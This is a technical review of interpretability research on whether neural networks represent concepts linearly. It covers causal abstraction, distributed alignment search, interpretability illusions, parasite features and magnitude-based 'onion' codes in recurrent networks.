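A perfect score with the product map doesn't show that the network calculates with *a*. Geiger and colleagues describe a counterexample, a circuit for hierarchical equality. Let *b* be +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let *a* be the same for the second pair. The correct answer is *ab*. The circuit computes *b* and *ab* directly from the four items, and its last step just copies *ab* to the output.

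Suppose we use the product map to swap *a* in this circuit. The map computes *a* by multiplying *ab* by *b*, replaces it with the source's value, and multiplies by *b* again to get a new *ab*, which the circuit copies to the output. The output is always the one that the "both equalities" algorithm would give. But the map compares the two pairs' results, and the circuit has no step that does so, because it already had the answer at the layer where we intervened.

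Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can always do this. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold and we put no limit on the map:

- **Countable inputs:** someone could list all possible inputs one by one. This holds for text and digital images, but not if inputs can be arbitrary real numbers.
- **Distinct vectors:** different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this is true of transformers with random weights, with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
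- **Reachable outputs:** at every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output without a tie. Some language models have tokens that they can never produce, though this seems to be rare in practice.
- **Enough room:** the network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
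- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

A case with four inputs and two neurons shows how the proof works. We choose a map φ that sends the four activation vectors to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so each coordinate alone identifies the input. If input 1 is the base and input 3 is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 1). No input produces (3, 1) without a swap, so we can choose which activation vector φ⁻¹ maps it to.

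The pair (3, 1) identifies both the source and the base, so we can work out the algorithm's answer. We pick an unused activation vector for which the network gives that answer, and let φ⁻¹ map (3, 1) to it. Such a vector is always available because small changes to a vector don't alter the answer. We can do the same for all twelve mixed pairs, and every swap then gives the algorithm's answer, whichever algorithm we chose.

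The full proof extends this construction to infinitely many inputs and to algorithms whose variables are spread over several layers. In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers for every combination of base and source, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Under the theorem, the map must be invertible but need not be continuous, so it can send similar activation vectors to points that are far apart.

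The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but it needs this only when an input is swapped with itself. That swap changes nothing, so the network's own answer must already be right. When the source is a different input, the construction can be made to give any output. We should therefore expect flexible maps to score well even on networks that can't do the task, which matches what is observed.

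Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Other philosophers, such as David Chalmers, replied that a system must also have the right causal structure, with separate parts that affect one another as the computation requires. Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise, but the theorem shows that it is still trivial to meet if the mapping is unrestricted.

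### What trained maps found

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could, starting with the hierarchical equality task. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task with over 99% accuracy.

The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, IIA for the "both equalities" and "left equality" algorithms was high in the early layers but dropped substantially in the third. A researcher who used only rotations would probably conclude that the network computes the equalities early and no longer holds them separately by the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was almost perfect at every layer, so the drop that supported this conclusion disappeared.

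The most complex map exceeded 80% IIA for the "both equalities" algorithm even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA.

Flexible maps can also hide differences between algorithms. In another task, the network had to compute an expression that can be written in two equivalent ways, much as xy + yz equals y(x + z). Each form corresponds to an algorithm with different intermediate variables. Rotations fitted one algorithm better than the other, especially in later layers, while non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly.

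The "first item" algorithm was the one exception to the general success, with IIA staying near 50% for all three classes of map. Sutter and colleagues looked for two inputs with the same activation vector, which would have violated an assumption of the theorem, but found none among 1.28 million inputs. When they trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it got over 99% of them right, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data.

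They concluded that the map was too small to store what the theorem's construction requires. Separating first items was also delicate. In the third layer, the closest vectors from inputs with the same two equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest vectors from inputs with different values. The map therefore had to separate inputs that the trained network had placed close together. So a practical map can't fit everything, but its failures may reflect its size as much as they reflect the network.

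### Names in Pythia models

The experiments on language models used indirect object identification, a task in which the model names the recipient of something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If we swap in the variable's value from a sentence where the giver was named first, the answer in the example should change to "Kristi".

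Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates at the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even when the weights were random. The two smallest models were harder to align after training than before, perhaps because their activation vectors had become too similar.

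The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every step tested, including before training began. A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

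Failing to find an alignment is not conclusive either. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model, one run never learned the task. Another was hard to align even with complex maps, which they attribute to poor training of the map. When they trained a map for the smallest model with random weights, its error stayed flat until about step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly, so anyone who had stopped earlier would have concluded that no alignment existed.

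### The dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a concept that a network stores and uses, such as *a* in the product code, but if they allow any map, they can find any concept in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

An arithmetic example shows the risk of relying on rotations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations can't find a variable for carrying the one. The model may store the carry non-linearly, or it may not use one. A slightly more flexible linear map did appear to find it, but even linear maps can succeed for the wrong reasons, as the next section explains.

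Researchers already use non-linear maps on language models. In a 2025 competition on locating variables inside these models, one entry added a multi-layer perceptron to DAS and reached an IIA of up to 100% at its best layers. The organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), cautions that further validation is needed to show that the model uses the variables this method finds. A simplified entry restricted the non-linear part to make it less expressive.

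One safeguard is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the IIA is just as high there, it isn't evidence of what the network learned. By this test, the eight-layer map's perfect score on the trained Pythia model is uninformative, while the rotation's score is informative. But it is unclear how to use the baseline when the two scores are close. Subtracting one from the other can mislead, because the smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than with random weights, and a negative difference makes little sense as a measure of how much of the algorithm they have.

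Another approach is to plot IIA against the complexity of the map, as *Pareto Probing* does with the accuracy of probes. For the largest Pythia model, the complexity needed for a near-perfect score fell during training, from eight layers to one or two, and finally almost to a rotation. This suggests that learning the task made the variable easier to reach, which no single score could have shown. As with probes, the curve doesn't establish how complex a map can be before its success stops counting as evidence. A curve would also have to account for k, because Sutter and colleagues found that swapping more coordinates raised IIA.

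### Names the map has never seen

The most informative check so far is to test a map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested on new sentences, but names from the training sentences could reappear. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the model with random weights. It still scored perfectly on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, where the rotation scored fairly high.

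The map's success on random weights therefore seems to have come from memorising particular names. On the trained model, the map must have relied on something that didn't depend on the names. This is the best evidence in these experiments that non-linear maps can be used to distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that hasn't.

The test on new names doesn't settle which class of map is right, since both linear and non-linear maps generalised on the trained model. The non-linear map did better, but we would expect that of a more flexible class whether or not the model represents the concept linearly. A map might also generalise by computing the answer itself. A trained language model probably represents who was mentioned first and who is giving the object, and a flexible map could combine these facts even if the model never does. Testing new names on a trained model that fails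 the task would help to rule this out, but Sutter and colleagues report the test only for the largest model, which succeeds at the task.

Geiger and colleagues, two of whom helped to invent DAS, focus their reply to the theorem on generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if only a very complicated map connects the two, because such a map does let us control the network's output. But they think it is a mistake to expect every true claim of this kind to explain something. They argue that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations, including after further training.

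They illustrate this with a child who can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the two pairs' results, the child should also manage it with arrows, as long as they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. They cite similar evidence from language models, where variables found with linear maps helped to predict which unfamiliar versions of a task a model would get right. One such task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an unfamiliar version might give the price in Turkish lira.

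On this view, linear maps are attractive because later layers can easily read a linear code, so a variable found with a linear map is more likely to be one that the network uses on new inputs. But Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. They also wrote that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores non-linearly. That is a reason to start with linear maps, but researchers would be unlikely to find such a variable if they have mostly searched with linear methods.

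*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks use the same algorithm, without using alignment maps or specifying the algorithm. The method creates many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, so the variants should share its algorithm. It then checks whether one network's activations resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. A score near 1 means the method can't tell the networks apart.

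On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found that their mechanisms differ. However, Sun and Toneva's method still assumes linearity, in the measure of similarity rather than in the map. It measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's. Two networks that carried out the same algorithm, one with a neuron code and the other with a product code, could therefore be wrongly classed as using different algorithms.

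### Why linearity looks better here

Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the Pythia models, because the rotations' scores followed the model's skill while the most complex map scored near 100% throughout. They say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also found that the rotations' IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

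Rotations scored close to perfect, but only once the model had learned the task. If the model had stored the variable in something like the product code, they would have kept scoring poorly even then. For this variable, at this layer of this model, a linear map is therefore nearly sufficient, and the extra freedom of a non-linear one adds little. This argument assumes that a rotation that passes the test corresponds to something the model uses.

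## How a linear intervention can succeed on a concept the network does not use

A rotation can pass a swap test even if the network does not use the concept being tested. This can happen when the rotation combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that changes the output, even though the network never connects the two.

### Two directions that work only together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the activations x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron also varies with the input but does not affect the output, so they call its direction disconnected. The second neuron could change the output but is always 0, so they call its direction dormant.

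Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, with activation vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the first neuron from the source gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Copying the second neuron changes nothing, because it is 0 in both vectors. Swapping the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between these two neurons, does change the output. This component is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base vector. The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, although the swap did not change the third neuron, which carries the input to the output in the original network.

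Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write which of the two names came first into the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a direction among that block's neurons, and another in the residual stream just after it.

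The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100%, the two names would be equally likely, and a negative number means the preference grew.

| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
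| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its output ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. (No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later layer, so there they removed the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

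They found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned. They expect similar directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the block's neurons will usually separate inputs that are already separated in the stream, and its output weights can write in almost any direction.

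### A dispute about the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test of removing the ignored part can reject a correct answer. They apply it to the third neuron of the copying network, which carries the input. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the neuron's original effect.

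That result depends on leaving the vector short. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output moves all the way to 5, but the illusory direction then passes the test too. Because the network has a single output, removing the part of either direction that doesn't affect it leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The test therefore can't separate the faithful direction from the illusory one in this network, although it can be informative for a block with 768 outputs.

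More generally, Wu and colleagues argue in their reply that activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. An ignored component therefore does not prove an illusion. They also consider the GPT-2 result a failed search, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. They add that log-odds can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure in the table is about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

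GPT-2 started with much stronger preferences than that, averaging about 33 to 1 for the correct name, so nearly halving the log-odds is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would reliably change the answer. They also studied factual recall, where a swap could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The reply's criticism is stronger there, because Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, and a direction fitted to one pair may not work for any other.

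The comparison with the whole block is the most persuasive evidence of an illusion in GPT-2. If the block passed information about which name came first to later layers, swapping all its activations should have weakened the preference for the correct name, but it slightly strengthened that preference. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block might instead contain two signals that normally cancel, which the swap separates. They think this unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result.

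### Activations that never occur naturally

The vector (3, 2, 1) cannot arise in the copying network without an intervention, because the second neuron is 0 for every input. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues show that interventions often produce such unnatural vectors. For example, suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates between natural vectors will eventually produce a vector outside the natural region, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the axes. In their experiments, DAS, SAE reconstructions and adding average differences between classes all produced vectors outside the natural distribution.

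Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Grant and colleagues call others pernicious because they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, one neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for every natural vector. To turn the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) from class B into class A, they add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the neuron's output is 0.5. The network now classifies the vector as A, but only because of this neuron, which natural members of A never activate.

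Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim. A change that never reaches the output can still undermine a claim about the neurons between the intervention and the output, though not a claim about the output itself. An intervention may also look harmless in the contexts tested but change the answer in another.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each swapped vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the swapped vectors closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The term doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling which departures from natural vectors are harmful.

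### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader problem in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature combines one direction that separates inputs by some property with another that steers the output, although the two are causally unrelated in the network. The network may use the first direction for another purpose, so it need not be disconnected, and the second may vary on ordinary inputs, so it need not be dormant.

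When the alignment map is an invertible matrix, swapping one of its coordinates changes the base's activation vector h_b to

h* = h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)] w

where h_s is the source's vector, r is the row of the matrix that reads the coordinate, and w is the column of the inverse matrix that writes it back. The two must satisfy r·w = 1 but may otherwise point in different directions. A linear map can therefore read one property and write to another.

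Consider a network with two neurons, g and n. Neuron g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it doesn't affect whether the network outputs "is" or "are". Neuron n is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and later layers output "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. "The man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so the verb is "is" for both.

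The map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) reads with r = (1, 0) and writes with w = (1, 1). It turns "the man" into (−1, 0) and "the woman" into (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives (1, 1), which changes the verb to "are". Copying from "the man" into "the woman" and undoing the map gives (−1, −3), and the verb is still "is". Both swaps therefore behave as if a feminine subject took a plural verb, though the network has no such rule.

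Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible matrix with this behaviour exists if the network meets three conditions:

- **Separation:** one direction separates the inputs by the concept, with a clear margin.
- **Steering:** another direction, not parallel to the first, controls the output once the activations are far enough along it.
- **Tight groups:** inputs with the same value of the concept are close enough together along the separating direction that a swap between them doesn't change the output.

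Like the theorem about unrestricted maps, this theorem requires the network to give the algorithm's answers when nothing is swapped, although it doesn't list that condition. The gender example doesn't meet the condition, because the network correctly writes "is" after "the woman", where the false rule requires "are". So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this example, even though swaps between different genders give the predicted verbs.

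Rotations need stricter conditions because they read and write along the same direction. In the example, the most that a rotation can add to n when swapping "the woman" into "the man" is 1, at an angle of 45 degrees. That moves n from −1 to 0, just short of the value needed for a plural verb. But if the first neuron were −2 and +2 for the two genders, the same rotation would move n to +1 and produce a plural verb. So a rotation can also succeed on a concept the network does not use if the inputs are far enough apart along the separating direction.

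### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues tested the false gender rule on Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both gender and number correctly. They applied a rotation, then an invertible 2×2 matrix that mixes two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of the two mixed coordinates. This map is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. The swaps strongly affected the verb, more than swaps using a rotation alone.

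In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, which suggests that rotations may find parasite features in real models too.

It is implausible that gender controls the number of a verb, but reasonable to hypothesize that a network adds using a variable for carrying the one. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers 91 for 27 + 64, which involves a carry. Replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer to 81. The more flexible map appeared to find this variable, with its best results at layer 20, but a rotation did not.

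Sutter and colleagues tested whether the model needed the map's two-dimensional plane by removing it from the residual stream at that layer. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. If the model had depended on this plane to carry, we would expect a much larger drop, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits require a carry.

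A small drop doesn't prove that the plane is unused, because language models can compensate for removed parts. Llama might store a second copy of the carry, or a later layer might recompute it from the digits. The model could then add almost perfectly without the plane, even if it normally uses the plane. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the result as strong evidence but not proof.

### Mapping the plane

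Mapping the effect of interventions across the whole plane is a more direct diagnostic. Sutter and colleagues choose points spread evenly over the plane. For each point, they take a random test prompt, move its activation vector to that point within the plane, and record how the output changes. They then mark where the activations of unmodified prompts fall in the plane.

The prompts with and without a carry formed two separate groups in the plane, but both lay in a region where the output didn't change. Moving a prompt from one group to the other therefore didn't change its answer, which is hard to reconcile with the plane representing the carry. Only moving a prompt out of this region, at right angles to the line between the groups, raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map for the false gender rule had the same structure.

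In the same kind of map trained on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B, prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separates the two kinds of prompt could therefore be the same as the direction that steers the verb's number.

To detect a parasite, it is safer to check whether each group lies in the region that produces its own output than to rely on perpendicular directions, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a sign of one. An invertible change of coordinates can change the angle between directions (see the second section), but it can't change whether a group lies in that region.

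### Controls for a linear result

A researcher who finds a concept with a linear map should run the same search on an absurd concept. Sutter and colleagues did this for the carry by training maps to make it change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, so success with 10 is little evidence that the model carries. In another test, they made a review's topic control its sentiment. Swapping between food and entertainment multiplied the odds of the intended sentiment by 37, even though the adjectives stayed the same. Testing a network with random weights can't replace this control, because such a network may lack the directions that let a map succeed on an unused concept in a trained model.

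Removal is a useful second control if the researcher also removes random subspaces of the same size. This control requires a task the model can already do, so Sutter and colleagues couldn't use it for the false gender rule.

A third control checks whether the swapped activations look normal. The obvious way is to measure how far each intervened vector lies from its natural neighbours, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that this works badly. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models and designed the pathways to stay inactive on all the test prompts. They then switched the pathways off to identify false successes, meaning successful interventions that depended on them. On a pronoun task, a randomly chosen false success was farther from its neighbours than a randomly chosen genuine one only 21–46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The false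 successes tended to look more normal, perhaps because a small change is enough to trigger a hidden pathway.

A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons' activations to stay within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This measure ranked false successes above genuine ones 82–100% of the time when individual neurons had left their normal ranges, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

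Searches can strongly favor such pathways. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the more visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is evidence against only one kind of pathway, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of false successes that used unusual combinations of normal values.

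Some parasites would pass any check for normality. In the two-neuron example, swapping the gender of "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 1), which is also the vector for "the women". Comparing this with a swap of the whole vector, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) does to assess learned directions, exposes the parasite, because the whole vector for "the woman" is (1, −1) and the verb stays singular.

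## A recurrent network that stores tokens by magnitude

When every linear search for a concept fails, the network may lack the concept or store it in a form that no linear map can isolate. The second explanation is much more convincing if someone can specify the non-linear form and test it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) does both for small networks that repeat a sequence of tokens.

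### Repeating a sequence from memory

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and keeps what it remembers in a state vector of fixed size. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state h at step t by

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is new content, which the network computes from the current token and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gate z_t has a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. At 0 the neuron keeps its old value, and at 1 it takes the new one. The gate also depends on the token and the old state, so it can change during the sequence.

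In the task, the network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker that tells it to repeat them. While repeating, it receives each token it has just produced as its next input. Only the state at the end of the sequence carries over from reading to repeating, so it has to hold every token and its position. Networks of every size tested, from 48 to 1,024 neurons, repeated at least 95% of new sequences without a mistake.

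### Two linear hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. To test it, Csordás and colleagues used a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to each position. Suppose the target output is "b d a c". The base might be "x d y c", with random tokens in the first and third positions, and the source "b p a q", with random tokens in the other two. If the hypothesis is right, copying the first and third subspaces from the source into the base should make the network output "b d a c".

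The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "b d" and "d a", each in its own subspace. This would suit a network that receives its own output, because after producing "d" it could look up the pair that starts with "d". (A repeated token would make the lookup ambiguous, so the network would need some further mechanism.)

Swaps based on one or both of these hypotheses worked well in networks with at least 256 neurons. In networks with 48 or 64 neurons, neither kind succeeded more than 1% of the time.

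The gates suggested a third possibility, that a small network stores tokens at different magnitudes. In a network with 1,024 neurons, the gates of different neurons closed sharply at different times, so each position had its own group of neurons. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together. If the gates are 1 for the first token and 0.25 for the second, the state becomes 0.75u₁ + 0.25u₂. Both tokens are then stored in the same neurons, with a larger weight on the earlier one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

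### Three digits in one number

We can store the digits 3, 1 and 2 in a single number in the same way:

3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 3.12

Rounding down gives the first digit, 3. To read the second, we subtract 3, multiply by 10 and round 1.2 down to 1. To read the third, we subtract that 1 and multiply by 10 again. We can't read a later digit without first removing the earlier ones.

Changing a digit is easier than reading it. Adding 0.6 turns a second digit of 1 into a 7, whatever the other digits are. But a linear swap can't replace the second digit alone, because there is only one dimension, so the swap must copy the whole number or nothing.

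In the network, each token has its own direction, and magnitude encodes only the token's position. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16 and so on, and adds the results. The weights after the first add up to less than 0.67, so the first token dominates. After the model outputs that token, it receives the token as input and subtracts its vector, leaving the second token dominant. All five toy models they trained repeated every validation sequence correctly.

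### Editing one layer of the onion

To test the idea on the real GRUs, they replaced the token at position j by computing

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

They learned one vector e for each token, plus g, γ, β and b, each with one number per neuron. The token vectors are the same at every position, and only the scale s_j changes. The table gives the percentage of sequences that were entirely correct, first without intervention and then for each test.

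| Neurons | Task itself | Swap, one subspace per position | Swap, one subspace per pair | Onion edit | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |

The onion edit works where both linear swaps fail. In a control that fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale could no longer decay, accuracy fell to 21%.

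The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because the gates there also close in order, and a mixture of decay rates can imitate that pattern. A successful edit therefore does not by itself establish a magnitude code, and the case for one in the small networks also depends on the linear tests failing there.

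At 256 neurons, a linear probe reads most sequences, but swapping single positions usually fails. Storing tokens in pairs would explain this, because a weighted sum can read a token from a pair, but changing the token means changing both pairs that contain it.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the linear searches had failed on the small networks only because such networks are hard to search. They trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence. With 64 neurons, these networks also solved the task, but pair swaps now worked 95% of the time and a linear probe decoded 89% of sequences. The onion edit worked only 41% of the time. The search can therefore find a linear code in 64 neurons when there is one.

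In this control, 64 neurons evidently had room for a largely linear code, so lack of space can't be the whole reason onion codes arise. Csordás and colleagues point out that an onion code needs only 30 directions, whereas a linear code has to distinguish all 270 combinations of token and position. But feedback seems to matter too, since it lets the network remove each token after producing it.

### Which definitions the code breaks

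The digit code meets some definitions of "linear" and breaks others.

| Requirement | Whose | Met? | In the digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vectors for separate items add up | Olah | Yes | 3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 3.12 |
| Adding a suitable vector changes one concept only | Park and colleagues | Yes | Adding 0.6 turns a second digit of 1 into 7 |
| A vector's length shows how strong the feature is | Olah | No | A first digit of 3 at one-tenth strength is 0.3, the same as a second digit of 3 |
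| A linear function reads the concept | Lee and colleagues | No | For random digits, the best one explains 1% of the variance in the second digit |
| The concept has its own linear subspace | Sutter and colleagues | No | All three digits share one dimension |

A linear function explains 99% of the variance for the first digit, so even within one code, whether the representation is linear depends on the position.

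Garg and colleagues distinguish linear storage from linear access, which is useful for describing the onion code. If we treat each combination of token and position as a feature, the state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active feature. The code therefore stores tokens linearly, and only extracting them requires a non-linear method. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, which is fair if that form requires separate directions for separate features.

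### More convincing than a flexible map

Unlike an unrestricted map, the onion edit can't compute the answer itself, because the vector it adds depends only on the position, the old token and the new token. The network, with its weights frozen, still has to produce the whole sequence.

The edit also has few parameters. With 64 neurons, it learns 34 × 64 = 2,176 numbers, whereas a separate vector for every token at every position would take 17,280. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 2,016 free parameters, before counting the assignment of coordinates to positions, so greater flexibility doesn't explain why the edit succeeded where the rotation failed.

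If the network stores tokens in layers, as hypothesized, a probe should have to remove them in order. In the 64-neuron networks, a probe that found the strongest token, subtracted its scaled vector and repeated this decoded 97% of sequences correctly. An ordinary non-linear probe, which predicted all positions at once, got 4%. A newly trained GRU decoder got 98% when it received its own output and 25% when it didn't. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present, as the ordinary non-linear probe did here.

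Comparing the onion edit with a linear swap is somewhat unfair, because the researchers tell the onion edit which token is present and which to write, whereas the linear swap has to take the new token from the source's activations. Csordás and colleagues reply that a swap using tokens read by peeling would make an identical change to the state. This is true whenever the peeling probe reads the tokens correctly, which it nearly always does.

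### Small networks and one narrow task

The clearest onion codes come from networks with at most 64 neurons, on a task very well suited to these codes. Repeating a sequence only requires reading the tokens in order from the beginning. A network that needed the fifth token first would have to remove the four before it. Csordás and colleagues accept that such codes can't serve as general-purpose memory.

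Numerical precision should also be a limit. With the toy model's factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a weight of about 0.0007, but in the 16-bit format tested, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. The GRUs still learned onion codes in that format, possibly by combining many neurons.

Transformers also don't have to pack a whole sequence into one vector as the GRU does, because attention can fetch any earlier token's vector directly. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that large language models might still benefit from magnitude-based codes, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

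Some vectors in language models seem to hold several items at once. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied the activation vector at the full stop after a list or sentence in seven language models. They could closely approximate this vector with a sum of terms, each combining a word with its position or grammatical role. An onion code is a special case in which each position contributes only a scale, but their method doesn't show which kind of sum a model uses.

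### Later searches for magnitude codes

In the most direct follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. They measured how much each sound changed the network's state. The changes became smaller later in the word, as an onion code predicts, but not in untrained networks. However, the direction for a given sound also turned from one position to the next, until at distant positions it was nearly perpendicular to its original direction.

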